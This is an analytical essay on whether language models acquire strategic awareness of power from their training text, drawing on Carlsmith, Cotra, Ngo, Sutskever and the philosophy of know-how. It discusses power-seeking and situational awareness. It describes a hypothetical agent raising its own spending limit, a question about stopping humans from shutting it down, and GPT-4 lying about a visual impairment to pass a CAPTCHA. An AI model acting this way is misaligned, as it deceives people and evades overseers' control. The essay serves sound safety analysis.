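# Whether what language models read about power and politics gives them usable strategic awareness

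## What strategic awareness requires and what the training text supplies

Strategic awareness, a term from research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), is a system's capacity to model the effects of gaining or losing power and to use that model when it plans. The term is relevant to large language models because they learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, much of which is about power. A language model trained on this writing can explain how Augustus kept the offices of the Roman republic but removed their authority. It is much less clear whether the same model could work out how its own actions would change its power, and would do so unprompted during a task.

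Carlsmith (2021) defines strategic awareness in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which examines whether AI systems might one day permanently disempower humanity. Power here means, roughly, whatever helps a wide range of agents reach a wide range of goals, such as money, allies, access and computing resources. A system that plans has strategic awareness if the models it uses in planning "represent with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot" of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. The system must therefore both represent the effects of power and use that representation to make its plans.

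Carlsmith offers two test questions for the condition of representation, both of which the system asks about itself. One is what extra computing power would lead to, and the other is what would follow "if I tried to stop humans from turning me off". The system's models should be good enough for it to answer both roughly as well as a person could, though Carlsmith treats awareness as a matter of degree. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, falls short because it can plan, but its model covers only the game.

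A language model can fail in the opposite way, by having sophisticated models of the world but not planning with them. Carlsmith remarks that a system like GPT-3, an early large language model, "would need to *use* those models in generating plans", even if they were suitably sophisticated. A system that writes an excellent business plan when prompted has not itself planned, unless it chose those words to bring about some outcome it was pursuing. The same is true of a chatbot that drafts a palace coup for a novelist. In a later essay, Carlsmith adds that a language model may be able to plan even if planning doesn't drive its output, and that a model with the basic awareness may still never consider the power-seeking options open to it, including some it would have preferred.

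Nobody can simply read plans off a neural network, so deciding what counts as "use" requires a test. Carlsmith's standard is that a system either does what the definition describes or does something "close enough to make no predictive difference". For example, assuming that human brains model outcomes and choose among them lets us predict that someone who wants to be in New York will buy a ticket, check the departure time and get up early, even if philosophers and psychologists dispute whether brains really work that way. We can therefore apply the standard by looking at behaviour rather than inner mechanism. A single output is rarely enough to judge by, because text from a GPT-3-like system need not show whether anything like planning produced it. Better evidence comes from changing how much a given kind of power would be worth to the system, holding the rest of the situation fixed, and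 seeing whether its choices change as a planner's would.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) defines situational awareness, an idea related to strategic awareness, as a system's awareness that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or in real use. A system could know both things without knowing what more computing power would do for it.

### From predicting text to taking action

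Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model and uses most of the training data. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections after wrong guesses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and yields a "base model" with broad knowledge. The model can better predict how a memoir continues after a minister loses control of the treasury if it has learned what else ministers tend to lose along with it. But the model only observes these events, because its predictions don't change what happens next in the memoir.

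Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good responses and on pairs of better and worse ones. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which a person or program scores the model's actions and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data for every stage of one model family. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion more of text chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the same family at 45 billion tokens, less than one percent of the pretraining figure. But token counts are a poor guide to influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits recent gains in capability increasingly to post-training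 and to extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining.

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions toward a goal, usually one a user states in ordinary language. Developers use software to give the model tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. Manus AI, for example, can search the web, write software and make purchases online. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same underlying models running as chatbots. So what a model writes about power in conversation may be a weak guide to what it does as an agent.

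### What the corpus holds about power

Commercial developers usually don't disclose the detailed make-up of their training text (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026), so the usable figures come from open collections. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text by topic and format, using small classifiers trained to reproduce a much larger model's labels. Politics made up 7.9 percent of the tokens (nearly 16 billion), literature 4.9 percent, crime and law 3.1 percent, and history a little over 2 percent. These shares are only a rough measure of writing about power. Each page gets a single topic label, so a novel about a coup counts as literature. Much of the text labeled as politics is presumably routine news.

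The shares also depend on decisions that developers make for unrelated reasons. One automatic quality filter that Wettig and colleagues examined raises politics to 12.4 percent and creative writing from 1.9 to 5.4 percent. Another, which favours educational pages, barely changes the share of politics and cuts creative writing to 1.3 percent. The training text of two models "trained on the web" may therefore contain quite different amounts of intrigue.

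What a model could learn from this text depends on the kind of text as well as the amount. Precepts are general rules, such as Machiavelli's advice to princes, the maxims of Sun Tzu, or a management column's tips on surviving a reorganisation. They are easy to repeat but often leave out the conditions under which they fail. Narratives (histories, biographies, novels and much journalism) link particular moves to particular outcomes. Their weakness is selection, because historians choose episodes already knowing how they ended, and novelists decide which moves succeed.

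Records of practice come from people who did not yet know how events would turn out. The open corpus described in *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) includes debates in the British House of Commons from 1918 onward and 40 million pages of American court decisions. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch collection that includes government and judicial text, newspapers, and writers' letters from the archives. Such material can be a small share of a corpus. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained only on historical text, including speech from London's Central Criminal Court. Its parliamentary debates came to 193 million tokens, less than 0.4 percent of the corpus, compared with 52.7 billion from digitised library books. Parliamentary records also preserve only what members were willing to say in the chamber, and the private bargaining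 beforehand mostly went unrecorded.

Training text also includes writing about AI itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built a blocklist to catch discussion of AI and of hostile non-human characters such as the computer HAL 9000, and it flagged 9.30 percent of their pretraining data. The share of sustained discussion is probably smaller, because a blocklist also catches passing mentions. Writing about AI is the only kind of text that deals with a language model's own circumstances: who can shut it down, what its developers monitor, and how fictional machines have responded to both. Tice and colleagues also found that changing the amount and tone of such text changed how often their models, answering as an AI assistant, chose the misaligned option in test scenarios.

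### One maxim, four uses

Knowing-that is knowledge of facts, such as that Turin is in Italy. Knowing-how is knowledge that shows in doing something well, such as playing the piano, whether or not the person can explain it. Philosophers have argued since Gilbert Ryle's work in the 1940s over whether one reduces to the other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* surveys the dispute. In practice, a language model's fluent statement of a rule can look like skill in applying it.

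A model can state the maxim "whoever controls the budget controls the department" and explain it: the person who approves spending can reward some colleagues and stall others, so people bring their plans to that person early. This is knowing-that, which a good encyclopedia also provides.

Applying the maxim to a described case is harder. Suppose a user describes a hospital department where the head has the title but a deputy signs every purchase order, then asks whose candidate will get the vacant post, without mentioning the maxim. A model with usable knowledge would identify the deputy's signing authority as the detail that matters. It would also identify when that authority doesn't matter, for instance if the hospital's board pays for posts out of a separate fund.

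In an assigned role, the model acts on behalf of a character, such as the deputy before a spring reorganisation, over twenty exchanges with other characters. It has to protect the deputy's signing authority without appearing to, concede something less important, and adjust when the head of department does something unexpected. This is closer to knowing-how. But the power at stake belongs to the deputy, and the prompt already makes clear that the exercise is about office politics.

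The system's own position is different again. Suppose an agent buys software and computing time for a research group, with a limit of $200 per purchase. Partway through a job, it finds that it needs $450 of computing time and that its login also gives it access to the settings page for the limit. Nobody has mentioned budgets, departments or power. An agent with strategic awareness would represent that wider spending permissions would let it finish this job and need fewer approvals for later ones, but that an administrator who notices may revoke the login. It would consider these consequences when choosing what to do.

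Carlsmith's definition does not specify whether the agent raises the limit. An agent that leaves the limit alone and asks for permission, because it foresees how the administrator would react, is as strategically aware as one that raises it. But an agent that raises the limit merely because an error message suggested it has not used a model of power, even though the log entry would look like an attempt to gain power. The behavioural standard can distinguish these cases by changing how useful a higher limit would be. If the limit reset to 200 dollars every night, or if this were the agent's last job, a system that plans with a model of its own power should see less value in raising the limit, while one that follows error messages would raise it as before.

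Only this last use satisfies the definition, because Carlsmith's test questions are about what would happen to "me". Success with described cases and assigned roles shows that the model has the knowledge this use would draw on. A role is also harder to distinguish from the system's own position in an experiment than in theory, because a prompt that tells the model it is a purchasing agent may describe its real situation or assign it another role.

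### Four positions

Some hold that reading is enough, because a model that predicts human writing well must already represent how power works and can plan with that representation once it has goals and tools. Carlsmith's remark that training on internet text seems ill suited to limiting a system's understanding of its strategic situation gives this view some support. Others hold that political skill comes only from acting among people who react and living with the results, so text teaches a model to talk about power but gives it little ability to handle it. A third view is that models act out characters found in text, and any strategic awareness belongs to the persona, the character that a model produces in its output. On this view, the purchasing agent will behave like a conscientious clerk or a scheming computer depending on which character the situation calls up. A fourth view is that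 pretraining supplies the facts about power, and reinforcement learning on real tasks teaches the model to use them.

These positions differ on whether models act on what they know, since a system could explain precisely why the spending limit matters and then ignore its own explanation. They also differ on whether a system can learn the effects of its own actions by reading about the effects of other people's, and on whether knowledge it can apply to a fictional deputy carries over to its own login and limits. Another question is how well the human record fits an agent's situation. The ministers and courtiers in the training text had reputations, one body each, and decades in which to build alliances, whereas an agent may lose its memory when the job ends, and its operator can run a thousand copies of it or none.

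## The view that reading is enough

People who think reading is enough argue that a system trained to predict human writing will learn how power works, because that knowledge improves its predictions.

1. People who sought power, or watched others seek it, wrote a good deal of the text that language models train on.
2. A system predicts this text better if it models what those people wanted, what resources they had and what they expected each move to bring.
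3. The text covers so many people and settings that a store of remembered episodes would fail on new ones, so the best predictor is a general model of how power works.
4. A system that plans can query this general model, using it to predict what would follow if some actor gained or lost power. The actor can be anyone, including the system itself.

Suppose a model has to continue a letter in which a duke's chamberlain advises putting off an audit until after the harvest. Grammar and period style help the model predict the next sentence a little, but it can predict better if it has worked out that the chamberlain's cousin keeps the accounts and that the chamberlain will therefore offer a harmless reason for the delay. On this view, the same ability would let a purchasing agent predict how an administrator will react to discovering that the agent has raised its own spending limit.

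### Why prediction might lead to understanding

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. He argued that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas drive their behavior, so a good enough predictor could deduce those too. He thought it might also go beyond the people it learned from. If asked what a person of great insight and capability would do, it could extrapolate from ordinary people to one who has never existed. If that holds for politics, a model could give better strategic advice than any in its training text.

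*Without specific countermeasures* (Cotra, 2022) gives the usual explanation of why training would produce understanding rather than a shortcut. A model that only has to be fairly good at predicting many kinds of text can rely on crude statistics, and one that only has to predict New York Times wedding announcements can memorise them. Neither method gives very high accuracy across many genres, because the statistics are too crude and there is too much to memorise. Training therefore pushes the model toward principles that hold across genres, such as cause and effect or "intuitive psychology". Power is plausibly another such principle, since depending on someone who controls the money works in much the same way in a memoir, a court judgment and an online complaint about a manager.

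### Carlsmith's reasons

Carlsmith asks more broadly why anyone would end up with AI systems that plan and are strategically aware. Carlsmith's main reason is that such systems would be useful. Strategic awareness is close to a basic ability to understand what is going on, deal with other agents and recognise the available ways to reach a goal. People who want help with business, military or political strategy will want systems that can find and use real levers of power. This is a reason to expect developers to aim for strategic awareness, whether or not text alone supplies it.

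Carlsmith suggests that for tasks with little training data, the most efficient approach may be to give one system a broad picture of how the world works and then adapt it to each task. In that context, Carlsmith remarks that training on internet text seems "ill-suited to limiting" a system's understanding of its strategic situation. If so, a developer who trains a model on much of the web has no good way to keep out knowledge about power, but it doesn't follow that the model has put that knowledge together or plans with it.

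Strategic awareness could also arise as a by-product. Training a system on a task that seems to involve no goals, such as predicting text, could produce internal computation that makes and carries out plans using broad models of the world. The designers might not expect this or be able to tell that it had happened. Carlsmith thinks awareness is more likely to arise this way the more useful planning and world models turn out to be.

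A sophisticated system might also infer strategically important facts from other information, in ways that people could not anticipate. For example, it might work out from the approval times on a research group's old invoices that nobody reviews purchases on Fridays, even if nobody had written that down. Cotra similarly argues that removing the obvious evidence about a model's own training would leave subtler clues, and that removing everything informative would destroy much of the model's economic value. If Carlsmith and Cotra are right, a developer could not prevent strategic awareness just by removing writing about power and politics, such as Machiavelli's, from the training data.

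### How well the steps hold up

The first difficulty is that a text is evidence of what its writer believes about power, which may be wrong. The "underlying reality" behind a political thriller is the novelist who wrote it, so a model that predicts thrillers well has learned what novelists believe about power. Carlsmith's definition requires reasonable accuracy about what power actually leads to. A very good predictor would probably learn to distinguish fiction from history, since a thriller and a work of history continue differently from similar openings. But histories are also people's accounts. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever described pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". A model can learn something about power that nobody noticed, but only if it left some trace in what people wrote.

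Training may not produce knowledge in usable form, even when that knowledge would improve prediction. Most next words depend on grammar and topic, and only a few depend on facts such as who controls the treasury. In Cotra's example, GPT-3 had information about language models and OpenAI but could not consistently predict text describing its own architecture, data and training. Cotra called this knowledge superficial because GPT-3 did not consistently use it, although doing so would have reduced its error.

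In a later talk, *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra (2023) expected this to change as models grew, and compared it to arithmetic. Smaller models had memorised common sums but could not carry the tens, while larger ones appeared to follow something more like a procedure. Similarly, a model might start with remembered sayings about budgets and later be able to work out who gains from a new approval rule. The revised version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives some support for this. It reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 85 percent of a set of challenging questions about its architecture and training, whereas earlier models had given inconclusive results on the same test.

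Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in late 2022 that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were big steps toward generality. After training on internet text, they could often perform a task that someone had just made up, given a couple of examples. Sutskever was less encouraging in the 2025 interview with Patel, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then brings back the first when a user points out the second. He compared such models to a student who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming and becomes one of the best at it, but has a worse career than a classmate who practised for 100.

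Sutskever added that it is hard to tell how a model relies on its pretraining data, so a mistake may only mean that the data covers the subject thinly. The training text contains centuries of writing about courts and cabinets, but probably very little about an AI agent that finds an unlocked settings page.

The words "including the system itself" also raise a problem, because a model could learn facts about itself without knowing that they are about itself. *Taken out of context (2023)* gives the example of an amnesiac Brad Pitt who learns facts about the actor Brad Pitt from a newspaper story but doesn't learn that he is that actor. *Lessons from a Chimp (2025)* similarly distinguishes a third-party understanding of how people evaluate language models from a first-party understanding that lets a model act differently when it is being evaluated.

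Cotra thinks that prediction rewards first-party knowledge too, because a model that understands its own training process can sometimes better predict what it will see. Carlsmith is less sure in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Pretraining text contains a lot about language models, but it may include little about the particular model being trained, and predicting tokens may not reward having much of a self-concept.

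Carlsmith's doubt seems reasonable for pretraining. Most of the people who wrote the model's training text had never heard of it, so knowing about itself would rarely help it continue their sentences. A working assistant is in a different position. Carlsmith imagines an AI butler, which would need roughly a human butler's awareness of its user, the time and what its actions affect, but a butler learns most of this on the job.

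### From having a model to using it

Even if all four steps hold, they show only that a planner *can* query a model of power. Strategic awareness requires that the planner does query it when it plans, and this is the weakest part of the argument.

Ngo told 80,000 Hours that GPT-3 had been surprisingly good at answering questions like "If you were an AI in this situation, what would you do?" Ngo acknowledged a "clear difference" between generating a plan and acting on it, but saw no barrier to such models acting on their plans once developers trained them in more realistic settings and gave them access to computers. Developers have since done both, and agents now carry out plans. But an agent can carry out a plan to buy computing time without considering how the purchase affects its own power.

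Ngo and colleagues accept that language models "don't reliably apply" their knowledge in all contexts. They expect this to improve because reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores a model using people's judgments, often rewards the model for using knowledge about itself. For instance, a model scores better if it understands what its supervisors want or can judge which actions are within its abilities.

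Ngo and colleagues give the example of a pre-release version of GPT-4 that needed help with a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block automated visitors. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot, then told a person that it had a visual impairment. It apparently chose this action using a fact about itself and a prediction of how someone would react. However, Ngo and colleagues note that some of their examples include prompts that encourage the model to reason about itself, whereas their main concern is agents that do so unprompted.

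Another defense of the step is that nobody could do strategic work well without consulting a model of power. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a forum essay, assumes that a system better than the best humans at military, business and political strategy could model power accurately, and so that superintelligence implies strategic awareness. Carlsmith warns against inferring that AI systems will need a capability to do a task because humans use it for that task, and calls the track record of such claims "quite poor".

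For example, Carlsmith considered it unclear whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, plans at all, though one might have expected the game to require high-level planning. Ngo thought such programs might have played so much that they learned rules of thumb, such as going left when the enemy approaches the base. An agent could likewise learn to request wider permissions whenever a job stalls.

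Developers can also supply the missing step from outside the model. Carlsmith describes automating a chief executive's planning with several systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. Together they plan with strategic awareness, though no single component does. A language model could provide the predictions, but it would predict whatever the developer chose, in this case the company's earnings, and that need not include how a plan would affect the system's own access or computing power.

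Sutskever told Patel about a person who lost all emotion after brain damage. The person was still articulate and could solve little puzzles, but took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions help people judge how well a course of action is going, and was unsure whether pretraining could supply an equivalent. A language model might likewise answer questions about power very well but lack whatever would make it use that knowledge when it acts.

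Ngo and Cotra rely on more than reading. Cotra's confident prediction is about Alex, an imaginary system trained first by prediction, then by imitating people, and then by reinforcement learning on many tasks. Cotra expects that by the end of this training, Alex will find it as obvious that it is a machine learning model as that dropped objects fall. Their disagreement with people who credit reinforcement learning is therefore only about whether that training mostly gets a model to use an understanding it already has from text, or has to build much of the understanding itself.

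### Advising others and acting for itself

If reading provides a general model of power that a system uses when it plans, the system should foresee consequences for itself about as well as it does for anyone else. The rival views imply a difference. If political skill comes only from practice, a model should be much better at giving political advice than at following it. If models act out characters, their performance should depend on which character the situation prompts them to play. If reinforcement learning trains models to use what they have learned from reading, the gap should be large before the relevant training and shrink afterwards.

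A fair comparison would use two versions of the purchasing agent's problem, neither of which mentions power. In one, the system is the purchasing agent. In the other, a user asks the system for advice on behalf of a clerk with the same spending limit and the same access to the settings page. Checking only whether the system raises its own limit would be misleading, because developers may have trained it to respect limits that it would tell a clerk to ignore.

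A better test would be a choice between two permitted requests, such as asking the administrator for a one-off exception or for a permanently higher limit. If the system's advice to the clerk depends on how many purchases remain, but its own request does not, that is evidence against the view that reading is enough.

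## The view that political skill comes only from practice

On the view that political skill comes only from practice, reading gives a model the same general rules and well-explained examples it gives a student of politics. Dealing with an administrator also takes judgment about which rule matters today, how hard to press and when to drop the subject. People develop that judgment by trying things with other people and seeing how they react.

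The view combines two claims. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing facts cannot by itself amount to knowing how to act. The political philosopher Michael Oakeshott added that people acquire this know-how only by working alongside someone who already has it. Someone could accept Ryle's claim and reject Oakeshott's, for instance by holding that a system can pick up know-how from text.

### Ryle's regress

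In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting some truth about what to do. Suppose a deputy in a hospital department has read every book of political maxims. One maxim is to let a rival make the first mistake, and another is to act before the rival can organise. If choosing well between them required a third maxim about when to wait, choosing that maxim well would require a fourth, and so on, so the deputy would never act.

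The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on knowing how sets out a simple version of the argument, with three premises:

1. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
3. To use knowledge of a fact, a person must contemplate that fact.

Contemplating a fact is an action, so it takes know-how. If know-how consists in knowing facts, and using a fact requires contemplating it, then a person must contemplate a further fact first, and so on without end. People do act, so at least one premise is false. Ryle's followers reject the claim that know-how consists in knowing facts.

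The other two premises are easier to give up. Perhaps only intentional actions require know-how, since a clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, while a clumsy person who trips does not. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without intentionally contemplating it, so the regress stops there. The philosopher Carl Ginet denied that contemplation is necessary at all, since people leaving a room turn the knob and push without formulating any proposition about doors.

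Brian Weatherson's later version is closer to politics. Applying one maxim to a situation rather than another can be intelligent or stupid, even without deliberation. If intelligent performance always takes know-how, and know-how is always knowledge of facts, the regress starts again. One reply is that an act can be evidence of know-how without being guided by it, just as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. Julia Tanney objects to replies of this kind in *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arguing that if some hidden mechanism applies the right knowledge at the right moment, its success is what needed explaining.

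A language model does have a hidden mechanism, the connections that training has adjusted. The regress argument can't settle whether these connections select the right consideration or only produce sentences that sound right, because that is an empirical question. But it suggests why adding one more precept to the training text or the prompt may not help. Ryle adapted a Lewis Carroll story about a student who accepts the premises of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the first ones are true then so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too and still does not draw the conclusion. A purchasing agent instructed to "consider how this affects your access" might similarly agree and carry on as before.

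### The ski instructor

In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the idea that know-how is knowledge of facts. As Barker explains in *Knowing How and Being Able* (2024), they began with ordinary sentences. Someone who knows when a film starts knows a fact that answers the question "When does it start?", such as that it starts at six. Likewise, they argued, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a particular way of riding is a way for them to do it.

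The obvious objection is that someone can know this fact without knowing how to ride. Hannah, for example, could learn it by watching John cycle past and hearing from him that this is a way for her to ride too. Stanley and Williamson answer that people can hold one fact in mind in different ways. Suppose John looks into a mirror, mistakes it for a window and sees a man whose trousers are on fire. He believes that *that man's* trousers are burning but not that his own are, even though he is that man. Hannah knows the fact about cycling only as an observer. To know how to ride, she would have to hold it under what Stanley and Williamson call a "practical mode of presentation".

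John's mistake is like that of the amnesiac Brad Pitt, and an AI agent could make it about its own login.

Critics complain that practical modes of presentation are obscure, or that they presuppose the know-how they are meant to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carlotta Pavese has proposed a more definite account, in which a practical representation resembles a computer program that breaks a task into the smallest operations the system can execute. On her account, anyone who represents a task this way can do it. An agent can break "buy $450 of computing time" into steps it can execute, but it is less clear that "keep the administrator's confidence" breaks down into steps at all.

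Stanley and Williamson also thought that a person could know how to do something without being able to do it, and gave the example of a ski instructor. In John Bengson and Marc Moffett's fuller version, Pat is a ski instructor who has taught complex stunts for twenty years. Some of his students have won medals, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. Bengson, Moffett and Wright asked 190 people about the case, and 81 percent judged both that Pat knows how to do the stunts and that he can't do them.

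Barker thinks these people were using "knows how" in a weaker sense. Pat knows how *one* could do the stunts, which is all his students need from him. He need not know a way for *him* to do them, and there may be none if, say, he has severe arthritis. Barker compares him to someone who watches an espresso being made on an expensive machine and learns in general how one does it, but shouldn't be trusted with the machine. Barker concludes that anyone who knows how to do something in the stricter sense is also able to do it.

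A well-read model resembles Pat in that it can explain to the deputy how to protect signing authority in a reorganisation. But Pat is an accomplished skier who has watched students try his advice for two decades and has presumably changed it when they fell. A model fresh from pretraining has never found out what happened to anyone who took its advice, so it is more like someone who has read every ski manual and skier's memoir.

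On the other hand, the gap between telling and doing is much wider in skiing than in politics. Pat still has to perform a stunt after describing it, whereas a model that drafts a tactful request to an administrator has written the request itself, and somebody only has to send it. A good deal of office politics consists of messages, agendas, minutes and proposals, all of which a model can write. It could still lack other skills, such as realising without a prompt that it should ask, choosing when to ask, and working out what a curt reply means. An agent may also fail because it lacks memory or permission to send email, but that isn't a lack of skill.

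### Oakeshott on books and apprentices

*Rationalism in Politics* (Oakeshott, 1947) argues that every practical activity involves two kinds of knowledge. People can put technical knowledge into rules, such as those in the Highway Code or a cookery book, and anyone can learn it by correspondence course. Practical knowledge exists only in use. Oakeshott thought that a master cannot teach it, but that a pupil can acquire it through "continuous contact with one who is perpetually practising it".

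Oakeshott argued that in medicine, diplomacy, military command and other arts that work on people, practical knowledge already enters into the diagnosis, so he rejected the compromise that books tell people what to do and practice teaches them how to do it. On his view, a person would need practice even to see that the deputy's signature is what matters in the hospital department. This claim is bolder than the claim that models can advise but not act. It is also easier to refute, because a model that had learned only from reading but diagnosed unfamiliar cases as well as experienced people do would disprove it.

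On this view, political practice comes before rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* explains that Oakeshott regarded rules as "abridgments" of customs, habits and skills. For example, somebody might condense what people do over years of running departments into "control the budget". The rule leaves out their judgment about when to ignore it, so applying it well takes some of the experience it came from. The entry adds that experience and judgment are fallible too.

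Oakeshott's political example is Machiavelli. A new ruler with no upbringing in government may find a convenient set of maxims in *The Prince*, as Pitkin puts it in *The Roots of Conservatism*, an essay critical of Oakeshott. Oakeshott called such a book a crib, like the translations schoolchildren use to get through a Latin lesson. But he did not accuse Machiavelli of mistaking the crib for the whole of politics. Machiavelli had spent fourteen years as an official in Florence, and offered the new prince his services as well as the book.

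It is harder to establish how much a written guide leaves out. Oakeshott's example was the wartime army, where intelligent civilians easily learned the technique of command from manuals such as *Advice to Young Officers*, but "always remained at a disadvantage" beside regular officers. The regular officers had chosen the career and served for longer, so the comparison doesn't show whether the civilians lacked something no manual could contain or had simply had less time to learn.

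Aristotle made a similar complaint at the end of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The sophists claimed to teach politics, although none of them practised it. The politicians practised it, apparently more by experience than by thought, but did not write about it. Some sophists thought lawmaking was easy because they could collect the best-regarded laws and choose among them, but Aristotle objected that choosing takes understanding. He thought such collections, like medical textbooks, were useful only to people with experience. Ryle's regress depends on the same difficulty of selection, and a language model's training corpus is a far larger collection to select from than any sophist had.

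However, Aristotle also observed that politicians had not managed to make statesmen of their own sons and friends, who should have learned if close contact with a practitioner were enough. This poses a problem for Oakeshott, who counted family tradition among the ways professional skill survives.

Pitkin objects that an appeal to tradition is useful only to people who already have a healthy tradition. A new nation, like a new ruler, has to find guidance elsewhere, and quickly. AI agents are in much the same position, since no older agents with decades of experience in office politics can train them. They could learn from human colleagues, but a colleague's methods may rely on a reputation or a memory that the agent does not have.

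### Three meanings of "tacit"

Many writers call practical knowledge "tacit", a term that the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi popularized by remarking that people know more than they can tell. The word can mean that nobody has written the knowledge down, that nobody could, or that people learn it only when others correct them. These meanings have different consequences for a system that learns from text. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), by the sociologist Harry Collins, helps to distinguish these meanings by dividing tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

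Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't, because it is secret, they assume everyone has it, or they don't realise that someone needs it. It is common in offices. Everyone in a hospital may know that the chair of the board owes the deputy a favour, for example, though no document mentions it. A model can't have learned this from its training text, but an administrator with thirty years' experience at another hospital wouldn't know it either. The model therefore lacks information, not skill, and an agent can get that information by asking someone.

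Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain. Polanyi's example was cycling. Riders keep their balance by steering into a fall, along a curve that depends on their speed and lean. Few riders could state this rule, and knowing it would not keep them upright. As Cheng reports in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026), Collins thinks science can fully explain the physics, and people merely calculate too slowly to use it while riding.

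Cheng thinks the obstacle is one of principle. In an old Chinese parable from the *Zhuangzi*, Cook Ding carves an ox, fitting each cut to the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones, the wear on his blade and much else, all of which depend on one another. Cheng argues that no list of if-then rules could capture this skill, and that the same must be true of the valuable abilities of language models. A complete set of readable rules for a model, Cheng reasons, would amount to an expert system, a program built from specialists' if-then rules, and expert systems proved much weaker than language models.

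The argument generalizes too quickly from the rule sets that people wrote to every rule set they could have written. But if Cheng is right, language models have acquired, largely from text, abilities that nobody can state as rules. That would count against the practice view, because it would show that knowledge can be learned by reading even when it can't be written down as rules. A model can learn to follow a rule that nobody has stated if it has been trained on enough examples of people following it.

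Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living among those who share it. It includes knowing how long to wait before asking a second time and when a request for "clarification" is really an accusation. These conventions vary from office to office and change over time, and people often learn them by getting them wrong in front of a colleague.

The practice view is most plausible for collective knowledge. In the recent article *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Sociology of Knowledge*, Collins argues that the way language models learn from the internet is not the same as socialisation. The models lack the early upbringing that gives people their moral understanding, and developers try to make up for this afterwards.

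Yet Collins himself learned to discuss gravitational-wave physics fluently by spending years talking with physicists in the field, without doing any of the physics. He calls this ability interactional expertise. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, nine researchers in the field compared his answers to technical questions with a physicist's. Seven could not decide which was which, and two took Collins for the physicist.

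Collins, though, had been talking with people who could object to a mistake. A model in pretraining has only read other people's conversations. Training corrects it an enormous number of times, but only about which word came next. If a memoir records a minister's clumsy threat, the model scores well by predicting it word for word.

### What text and networks can hold

The parliamentary debates and archived letters in some open corpora are partly political practice itself, although the practice view tends to treat the training corpus as a collection of manuals. Oakeshott remarked that when painters write about painting they discuss only technique, because they have already expressed the rest in their pictures. A politician's equivalent of a picture is often a speech, letter, memorandum or motion. A model can read a minister's evasive answer, the follow-up question and the minister's second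 attempt, but not the answers the minister considered and rejected.

Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) examines whether a network could hold the unstated rules behind such exchanges. It applies the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge, in which a system tacitly knows a rule if it does not represent the rule explicitly but has some internal structure that corresponds to the rule and guides its behaviour. Behaving as the rule describes is not enough, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

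Budding illustrates Davies's conditions with a small imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". There are three:

- **Semantic description:** the inputs and outputs must mean something, as sentences do.
- **Causal systematicity:** a common internal mechanism must handle inputs that share a meaning, so that every sentence about the Eiffel Tower leads to "Paris" by the same route.
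- **Syntactic structure:** those inputs must share some internal property that sends them down that route.

A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers without any common mechanism. Researchers can test for a common mechanism by changing part of the network and checking whether the answer to every Eiffel Tower sentence changes, since altering one memorised pair would change only the answer to that sentence.

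Davies doubted that neural networks could have the required structure, because they represent a word slightly differently in each context. For example, "coffee" produces slightly different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similar patterns are enough if they lead to the same processing, and argues that language models do represent similar meanings with similar patterns. As evidence, Budding cites an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's internal connections so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The model then answered paraphrased and related questions as if the tower were there. Budding calls such evidence convincing but preliminary.

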